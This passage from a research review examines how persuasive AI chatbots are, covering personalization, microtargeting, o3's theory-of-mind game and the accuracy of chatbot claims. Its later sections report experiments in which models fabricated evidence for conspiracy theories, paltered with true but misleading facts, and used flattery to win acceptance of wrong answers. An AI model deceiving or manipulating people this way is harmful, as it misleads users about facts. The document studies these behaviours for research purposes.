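4. They rated the proposition again.

The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, its instructions were to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more persuasive.

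The researchers measured how likely participants were to end up agreeing with their opponent's side, adjusting for their initial opinion. They reported the results as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The last column of the table converts the odds to probabilities, using an invented starting probability of 40%.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval | Example: share who end up agreeing |
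|---|---|---|---|
| Human without data | – | – | 40% |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 36% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 45% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 55% |

The figure for GPT-4 with data comes from three steps:

- A probability of 40% means odds of 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67.
- Raising these odds by 81.2% gives 0.67 × 1.812 = 1.21.
- Odds of 1.21 mean a probability of 1.21 ÷ (1 + 1.21) = 55%.

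An 81% rise in the odds is therefore a rise of about 15 percentage points in this example. If only 10% of people had agreed after debating a human, the same rise in the odds would increase that share to about 17%.

Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4%. The 64.4% figure excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive, and it doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

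### The correction to the debate study

GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents when it had personal data, but not without it. Showing that the data made the difference requires comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly. The original article reported that the difference between them was statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version.

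Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that the earlier P value was a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.9% to a rise of 127.6%. The researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage from personalization.

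Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates. A rough calculation from the width of the interval suggests that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only a rise in the odds of about 80% or more. The result is therefore compatible with either a large benefit from personal data or none.

The debate format also makes the effects hard to compare with those in other experiments. Participants wrote arguments for their own side, and they tended to move towards that side in every pairing except GPT-4 with personal data. In a simpler analysis, people who debated GPT-4 with personal data ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's position on the five-point scale than people who debated a human. That equals about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but part of the gap arose because people who debated a human tended to move away from their opponent's position.

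### What GPT-4 did with the data

Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference between GPT-4's debate writing with personal data and without it on measures such as emotional tone, analytical language and pronoun use. If GPT-4 had used the data to play on people's feelings, its writing should have changed. Both versions relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge. The human debaters told more stories, appealed more to similarity and expressed more support and trust.

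Salvi and colleagues suspect that personal data affected which issues GPT-4 raised rather than how it wrote about them. On school uniforms, for example, it might stress the cost of clothes when addressing an unemployed parent and discipline when addressing a conservative. Choosing a reason that matters to the listener can be rational persuasion, as in El-Sayed and colleagues' example of recommending a train for its speed or its low emissions. It is more doubtful when what matters to the listener is inferred from a stereotype. Salvi and colleagues call the mechanism an open question, and the data may have done little to make GPT-4 more persuasive.

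Human debaters were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same personal data. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4 understood people better, because the humans had just a few minutes to read the data, work out how to use them and write an argument.

About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI, and people who thought their opponent was an AI tended to shift further towards its position. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have guessed that a good argument came from one. Adjusting for whether participants thought their opponent was an AI reduced the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over humans only slightly, from 81.2% to 70.2%.

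### Three methods on a much larger scale

The 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a much more precise estimate of what personal data add. They compared chatbots with and without data about the person, using three methods of personalization:

- **Prompting:** The chatbot's instructions included the person's initial rating of the policy and a written explanation of it.
- **Training on examples:** The researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, together with the opinions and explanations of the people involved and nine further facts about them, such as age, gender and party.
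- **A personalized reward model:** The model that picked the most persuasive candidate reply also had all of these data about the person.

Across all methods, personalization raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Without it, the effect was 8.5 points, so personal data made the chatbots about 5% more persuasive. Telling a chatbot to focus on information added about five times as much as personalization did.

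The 11 separate estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94 percentage points, and the highest came from combining the personalized reward model with training on examples. The precision-weighted average was about 0.4 points for prompting alone and 0.7 for the versions with a reward model. Chance could easily explain that gap, so these results don't show that the versions with a reward model worked better.

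The researchers' use of prompting was also close to tailoring, because it gave the chatbot people's opinions and reasons but not their personal characteristics. The ordinary chatbot could learn much of this during the conversation, so the comparison mainly measures the advantage of knowing someone's reasons from the start. The other two methods included personal characteristics, but the experiments did not separate their effect from that of stated opinions.

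An effect of 0.43 points may still matter to a campaign. If a chatbot is already talking to millions of voters and the campaign holds their data, adding the data to the chatbot's instructions costs very little. But such a small gain contradicts the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by finding each person's weak point.

### Earlier tests of microtargeting

Researchers were looking for this kind of leverage before chatbots became popular. Microtargeting, or fitting political messages to individuals or small groups, became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could microtarget effectively. Participants reported up to nine demographic and political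 attributes, and GPT-4 immediately wrote each of them a persuasive message of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions against China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

Some messages used the person's real attributes, others used false ones, and a third set used none. Their average persuasive effects were:

- 4.8 points with the person's real attributes
- 3.1 points with false attributes
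- 6.2 points with no attributes

Messages using real personal attributes showed no sign of being more persuasive than messages using none, and the difference between them could be due to chance. On China and NATO, the targeted messages were significantly less persuasive than the general ones. Using more attributes didn't help either, and no single attribute worked better than the others.

The messages with false attributes were only half as persuasive as the general messages, which shows that GPT-4 was changing its arguments. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the ones that appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have relied on crude stereotypes of each group, which could put people off. A 200-word message focused on what a middle-aged Democrat supposedly cares about has less room for the strongest general argument.

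The experiment used one model and one way of prompting it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that a null result for demographic data does not show that personalization fails in general. Argyle and colleagues, who found no clear benefit from customized messages in 2025, likewise tested only some ways of tailoring a message to its reader.

### Messages matched to personality

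Studies of personality have produced more positive results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3 to write iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "extraverted and enthusiastic" and "reserved and quiet". Participants saw the two advertisements side by side and said which was more effective for them. They also completed a personality questionnaire.

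In the larger of the first two experiments (471 participants), people who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extraverted advertisement by an extra 0.29 standard deviations. The figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness to new experiences, and agreeableness made no detectable difference. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also found that people rated political advertisements matched to their personality as more persuasive.

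These results show that language models can write to suit a personality. The results are weaker evidence of leverage, because an extravert can prefer the livelier of two advertisements without becoming more likely to buy a phone. Someone can also rate a political advertisement as persuasive because they already agree with it.

The personality studies also tested whether the advantage depends on concealment. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and others that it had also targeted them by personality. Neither disclosure significantly weakened the link between personality and preference, though each group had only about 160 people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which political advertisements matched to personality kept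 an advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

If manipulation depends on the influence being hidden, as one account holds, a warning should have removed most of the advantage of matching. The advantage persisted, which suggests that matching works at least partly through open appeal, as when a reader enjoys a familiar style. It could also mean that people cannot correct for an influence even when they know about it, which would be more worrying. Ratings of advertisements are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

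### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the main tests. The last column shows the gain from personal data over the same kind of message without that data or, in the personality studies, over a message that fits the person less well.

| Study | Data about the person | Format | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debate | Agreement | Odds +48.7%, not significant |
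| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinion, reasons and up to nine other facts | Conversation | Agreement | +0.43 pp |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | One message | Agreement | −1.4 pp, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues, first experiments | Personality | Advertisement | Preference between advertisements | Positive for three of four traits |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Advertisement | Rated persuasiveness | Positive |

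Much of the disagreement between studies arises because they measured different outcomes. Using personal data most clearly improved what people thought of a message, while studies that measured opinions on an issue found small or uncertain gains. The advertising studies used personality data, whereas the opinion studies used mostly demographics and stated views, so we can't tell how much personality data would change opinions in a conversation. Salvi and colleagues expect it to work better than demographics, but their experiment did not test this.

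Sample size explains why the debate study's result looked so different from those of the 2025 political experiments. The debate study's confidence interval for the effect of personal data includes values close to zero, so the results don't contradict each other. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find significant, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample.

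Personal data may also have been more useful in the debates because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of point mattered more. A chatbot that makes 20 claims in a conversation is likely to mention something that matters to the listener even without personal data, and it can follow up on whatever the person says. This can't be the whole explanation, since personal data didn't help GPT-4's single messages either, and GPT-4 had no chance to learn from the reader in those.

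Personal data can also help only as much as people differ in what persuades them. Take two arguments for a congestion charge, cleaner air and faster buses, and an audience made up equally of parents and commuters. (These numbers are invented.)

- Cleaner air moves parents 10 points and commuters 8.
- Faster buses move parents 8 points and commuters 10.

Using either argument on everyone has an average effect of 9 points, and giving each group its best argument has an effect of 10. Knowing the audience perfectly therefore adds only 1 point, and it would add nothing if the same argument worked best on both groups. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as support for theories that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways.

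### Persuading without reading the target

A chatbot might not need personal data about someone if it could work out what they know and want from the conversation. Psychologists call the ability to understand other people's beliefs and desires theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, uses this ability to plan its persuasion.

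In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal has three effects, such as those on AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five. Learning two of the four missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to choose a different one. A good persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and values, then reveal only the right facts.

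Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader picks a fact at random *n* times, possibly repeating some, the chance of success is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that the remaining picks include both helpful ones. The result is highest at six picks, at about 7.5%.

The researchers ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a simple bot that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions but never volunteered anything. The second was a person playing a role with assigned values, and the third was a person acting on their own values. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it could not. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

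| Target | Persuader | Target's knowledge and values hidden | Target's knowledge and values shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Person in a role | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person in a role | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to discover the target's knowledge and values for itself. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, including some that hurt its case. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect poor planning or difficulty with an unhelpful partner rather than a lack of theory of mind.

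o3 persuaded people much more easily than it persuaded the bot, even though it made less effort to find out about them. When people played roles whose values were hidden from o3, it asked about their knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game and still succeeded in about half of the games. The same facts would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of those games. Some people volunteered useful information, and some may have gone along with o3 when they had nothing to lose. When people had their own values, o3 could also try to change what they cared about, as in one conversation where it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

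These results are evidence against the idea that AI persuades by working out what will convince a particular person. A chatbot can succeed by making many generally appealing points, which would also explain why personal data added so little in the 2025 political experiments. However, o3 is more than a year old, and newer models may be better at asking questions and planning around the answers.

When someone else supplied information about a target, o3 could use it very well, and its success against the bot rose from 6% to 65%. The rise from 43% to 94% with real people is less reliable, because it rests on only 41 games and was not statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. With role-playing targets, the improvement could also have been chance.

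Such information is unusually valuable in the game because a fact that persuades one target can put off another. Most arguments about public policy aren't like that, but a sales conversation or a negotiation may be closer. In those settings, knowing what someone hasn't found out could matter more than knowing their fears or personality. A persuader who knows this can choose which facts to leave out, and can therefore mislead someone who reasons well without telling them anything false.

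## Do false claims persuade as well as true ones?

If people respond to evidence rather than to anything that looks like it, a chatbot should be less persuasive when its claims are false, at least when listeners know enough to notice. Fact-checks of the political conversations test this, and experiments in which chatbots deliberately argue for falsehoods test it more strongly.

### Accuracy in the political experiments

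Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim in their 2025 experiments from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. Professional fact-checkers also rated the accuracy of the claims in a sample of messages, and their average ratings correlated at 0.84 with the model's.

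The most persuasive versions of the chatbot were often less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, versus 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in the second experiment and 72% and 82% in the third. The table shows how some other changes affected accuracy and persuasion.

| Change to the chatbot | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) | Persuasive effect (pp) |
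|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | −12.5 | +3.5 |
| Reward model choosing Llama's replies | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Llama trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +4.9 | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Large Llama model told to fabricate information | −2.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |

Newer models were not always more accurate. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 percentage points more than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were more accurate, so size does not seem to explain GPT-4.5's lower accuracy.

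Accuracy was also lower in the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive. In these, 30.0% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Because the chatbot also made far more claims, the number of inaccurate ones rose even more steeply:

- Most persuasive conversations: 22.5 claims × 0.300 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims
- Average conversation: 5.6 claims × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

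(The July 2025 preprint reports 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which gives 6.6 inaccurate claims.) The number of accurate claims also rose, from about 4.7 to 15.8. Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore heard over three times as many accurate claims as usual and over seven times as many inaccurate ones.

### Falsehood as a by-product

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these figures fit two explanations. False claims might make a chatbot more persuasive, perhaps because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Or they might be a by-product of making many claims. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of those it can state reliably and start producing less reliable ones, although the experiments did not test this.

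Instructing the chatbot to fabricate information made it no more persuasive, which favours the by-product explanation. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. For a chatbot making 20 claims per conversation, that would be one extra inaccurate claim every two conversations, on average.

The researchers also compared all the combinations of model, strategy and training, accounting for both the total number of claims and the number that were inaccurate. Combinations with a larger number of inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive than others with the same total in any of the three experiments. False claims therefore had no detectable advantage over true ones, but this analysis does not establish whether they had a disadvantage.

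In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. If listeners had been ignoring the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better than the total did. But the comparison involves only 13 groups, which differed in much more than accuracy. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

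### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

In an ordinary debunking experiment, the chatbot argues only for the true side, so the results can't show how well it would persuade people of the false one. Costello and colleagues (2026) therefore had chatbots argue both for conspiracy theories ("bunking") and against them ("debunking"). Their four experiments had 3,996 American participants, who each named a theory they were unsure about (rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0 to 100 scale) and talked with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An AI fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true.

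The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard model, and the instructions in both allowed the model to invent evidence. The third used the standard model but instructed it to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. An AI with web access then checked the claims supporting the assigned side. The table counts claims it rated below 40 out of 100 as false.

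| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief after bunking (points) | Fall in belief after debunking (points) | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" (supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft) to control people's behaviour.

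There was no control group, but belief barely changed in the control groups of earlier conspiracy experiments. It is harder to tell whether the equal averages mean that false claims were as persuasive as true ones, because bunking had other advantages that could have made up for weaker evidence. In the first experiment, participants rated the bunking AI higher for new information (6.2 against 5.1 on a ten-point scale), strength of argument and collaborativeness. They had also chosen theories they found partly credible, so the bunking AI encouraged their suspicions while the debunking AI challenged them.

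Participants did not see the bunking AI as more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking with it. If they had recognized many of its claims as false, we would expect the opposite.

Very large changes were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale could explain part of the gap. Average belief started at 55, which left more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

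### Correcting the false claims

After giving their second rating, participants in the bunking group read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with another AI that rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails was 10% sure afterward.

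These results show that people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least within a few minutes. The conditions were also ideal for a correction, which came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the first AI might have misled them. People who have talked with a dishonest chatbot outside an experiment are unlikely to get a correction like this.

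The false case may also have kept some of its effect after correction. Participants who heard only the debunking ended about 12 points below where they started, a larger fall than in the corrected group. However, the correcting AI had instructions to rebut particular claims rather than the whole theory, which could also explain the difference.

### Limiting a chatbot to true claims

Instructing the AI to be truthful reduced the bunking effect by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed the debunking effect. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of bunking conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

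We can estimate how persuasive the AI was when it did argue for the theory. The average rise across all the bunking conversations was 4.6 points, so the other 85.2% must have averaged about:

(4.6 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 ≈ 8 points

Without the instruction, the rise was 11.9 points. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the reduction and changing sides for about 3. The weaker arguments therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as changing sides, to which Costello and colleagues largely attribute the reduction.

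The comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment. Participants averaged 48 years old in the third experiment and 59 in the second. The new instructions both asked for truthfulness and removed the permission to invent evidence, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated.

The result still shows how truth can have an advantage even when listeners cannot recognize it. There are usually fewer good facts for a false theory than against it, so a speaker who argues for it using only facts has less to work with.

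### Misleading people with true statements

An AI restricted to true claims could still raise belief in false theories, which suggests that it was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot trying to persuade someone that the Moon landings were faked could truthfully say that NASA probably erased its original tapes of the first landing, that the flag seems to ripple in the footage, and that the US government was desperate to beat the Soviet Union. It would leave out the surviving broadcast recordings, the rod that held up the flag, and the rocks that the astronauts brought back.

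Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion the claims support. In the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The AI did not need many false claims to be persuasive, even when it had permission to make them.

These conversations were not a random sample, and the AI may have been more accurate when discussing theories with more real evidence behind them, which would also be easier to promote. But if paltering works this well, checking claims one at a time gives limited protection. A fact-checker or a listener could look up every sentence in the Moon example and find that each was true.

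### How four newer models behaved

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its developer's standard safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
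|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused to take part in another 15.6%, so people who talked with it became less convinced of the theory. This shows a capable model can resist such instructions without a reminder to be truthful. It does not show how OpenAI achieved this or whether its other models behave the same way.

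Results from the other three models are strong evidence that false claims can persuade people. When Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories, more than four in five of their claims were false, yet belief rose by 21 and 16 points respectively. When they argued against the theories, belief fell by 18.5 and 25.3 points. Arguing for the truth therefore changed beliefs more than bunking did with Gemini, but slightly less with Grok. Claude also changed beliefs more when bunking. A higher share of false claims did not make a model more persuasive, since Claude had the largest bunking effect of the three and the smallest share of false claims.

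### What people would post online

True claims had a much clearer advantage in what participants were willing to post publicly. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post something supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post something opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

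Bunking had far less effect than debunking. The share who would publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after those with Grok, but both increases just missed statistical significance. The change was smaller for Gemini, and GPT-5.2 lowered the share by 20.8 points. Even when Costello and colleagues counted only the conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking did.

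Belief moved by similar amounts in both directions, so the change in belief cannot explain this gap. People may hesitate to publish something that could turn out to be false, because being wrong would damage their reputation. Someone who has just become 70% sure of a conspiracy theory might keep it private, while someone who has begun to doubt it has a good reason not to post it. For ethical reasons, participants did not publish anything, so the experiment measured only what they said they would do.

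### Whether listeners notice false claims

In the contests with expert persuaders, participants rated how much they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between these ratings and the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Errors in the automated fact-checks would weaken the measured correlation, but it should still have been clearly visible if participants had been good at detecting falsehoods.

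People might do better if they could get to know a particular chatbot. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled down to match it. The first three experiments worked as follows:

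1. Participants, who were American students, chose between two answers to each of 30 questions and rated their confidence.
2. They discussed four of the questions with an AI "advisor", GPT-4.5, which had permission to give false information. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.
3. They discussed a fifth question, on which the AI always disagreed with them.

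Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participant's view on the fifth question | Feedback | AI previously always right | AI previously half right | AI previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
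| Second | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | Confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People who got feedback relied less on an AI that had misled them. Without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right; the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The rates in the first two experiments look especially high partly because people were so unsure that guessing alone would have made about 40% of them switch, compared with only about 3% in the third.

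The third experiment also included an AI that asserted that an answer was correct without giving reasons. On the fifth question, where the AI was always wrong, this version changed 17% of participants' answers, compared with 42% for the version that held a conversation. The conversation therefore made people more likely to accept a false answer. This fits the idea that people respond to what looks like a good explanation, although a conversation also provides things like attention and encouragement.

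Paltering was rare in these experiments, apparently because the AI was allowed to lie. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations. Only 1.4% of all conversations, including those with human advisors in a fourth experiment, contained misleading statements but no false ones.

Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When the AI's first message included flattery, the odds that the person would accept the AI's answer were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for the person's opening message. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a hint that it helped.

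### Suspicion without resistance

Participants were partly aware of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated how often the AI had said incorrect things on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.0 for the AI that had always been right and 4.0 for the one that had always been wrong, yet people followed both equally often. In the first experiment, participants who received feedback gave the always-wrong AI only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% still accepted its next answer.

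Participants in the first experiment also struggled to tell mistakes from deception. They thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong AI had made honest errors and that it had instructions to mislead them. The difference matters because someone who suspects an honest mistake may check one answer, while someone who suspects deception should distrust the rest as well.

Trust in the AI started high and tended to fall when people saw it make mistakes. In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, people seemed to become warier after resisting a wrong argument. They earned money for correct answers, whereas the students had no financial reason to be careful. The students also had only five short conversations, so the results may not apply to people who have used the same assistant for months.

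### When truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments to see whether the AI was more persuasive when it was right. They used only the first and final conversations, in which the truth of the AI's answer did not depend on its track record. When the AI disagreed with a participant, it changed their answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong.

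This advantage depended on how confident the person was. The researchers estimated that being right made the AI about 1 percentage point more successful with someone who was 50% confident, and about 17 points more successful with someone who was 90% confident. People who were confident and correct were hardest to persuade, probably because they knew something that conflicted with the AI's argument.

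This pattern helps explain the conspiracy experiments, for which Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure. Such people have little knowledge to test a claim against, so true and false arguments should persuade them about equally well. A fairer test of people's ability to detect falsehoods would use a subject they know well. Even then, confidence is an imperfect guide to knowledge. The students were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of those were wrong.

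The AI also had more trouble defending wrong answers. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days would be half its final size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more by day 10. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54% of the time. Across all the questions, it abandoned a wrong answer in 8.0% of conversations and a right one in only 1 of 1,467. Excluding the conversations in which it gave up, the AI's overall advantage when arguing for right answers just missed statistical significance, but the link with confidence became stronger.

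The fourth experiment compared the AI, now GPT-5, with other participants who acted as advisors. Human advisors changed people's answers 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI's rates were 78% and 63%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisors did worst when defending a false answer they had rejected themselves, succeeding only 26% of the time. They may have found it hard to argue convincingly for something they did not believe, which would make false claims less persuasive from a person than from an AI. But the gap between true and false claims could also have been larger for humans than for the AI by chance.

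## Is being moved by many claims a rational response?

People who know little about a subject accept a chatbot's false claims almost as readily as its true ones. This does not make them irrational, since a patient who believes a doctor without reading the medical trials cannot tell true claims from false ones either. Whether listeners are responding sensibly depends on why more claims persuade them more. Hackenburg and colleagues name three possible explanations in their 2026 study of expert persuaders, and say that their data cannot distinguish between them:

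- Each claim adds a little weight to the case.
- People differ in what would convince them, and a longer list of claims is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener.
- People take the number of claims as a heuristic cue, without weighing the claims themselves.

### Three arguments or nine

In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested how the number of arguments affects persuasion. They had students read an editorial in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The editorial gave either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak according to a pilot test. Some students read that the exam would start the following year, when it might affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* summarizes the results, which the table shows.

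| Readers | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exam would not affect them | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded more than three |
| Exam might affect them | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded less than three |

Students who would not have to sit the exam seem to have followed the rule that more arguments are better. Those who might have to sit it examined the arguments, so adding six weak ones made the case look worse to them.

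*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) explains that people need both motivation and ability to examine a message. Someone who wants to judge the arguments but lacks the ability may have to rely on cues instead. Many people who discuss policy with a chatbot are probably in this position. They may care about the answer, but they know little about the subject and have no time to look things up.

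*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes one such cue, the rule that "length implies strength". People may learn this rule because, in their experience, strong messages tend to be longer and more detailed. Wood and colleagues found that people who knew little about a topic relied on it. This reliance could help explain why AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the issue.

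People who aren't paying much attention aren't always swayed by the number of arguments. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, gave students two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable person. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six. The other students responded to how likable the person was, and the number of arguments made no difference. More arguments can therefore persuade people who are thinking carefully, while others may rely on whichever cue is most obvious.

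These experiments also rely on a weak definition of a strong argument. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* and related work classify arguments as strong if people who think about them have mostly favourable thoughts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) criticizes this definition and cites the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who pointed out that it protects the theory from being disproved. If careful readers were unmoved by the "strong" arguments, researchers could conclude that the arguments had not been strong. An invented statistic also counts as a strong argument under this definition if readers find it convincing. The 1984 experiment therefore shows that involved readers responded to the content, but not that they could recognize good evidence.

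### Weak arguments, memory and time to think

The three explanations make different predictions, shown in the table.

| Test | If each claim adds weight | If one claim matters most | If the number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding weak arguments | Little gain, or a loss if they make the case look poor | Little change | A gain |
| What people remember | Many of the claims, unless they updated as they went along | The claim that mattered to them | That there were many claims, but few details |
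| More time before replying | A gain for good claims and a loss for bad ones | Little change, unless they find a flaw in that claim | A smaller effect |
| Persistence | Fairly long | Fairly long | Short |

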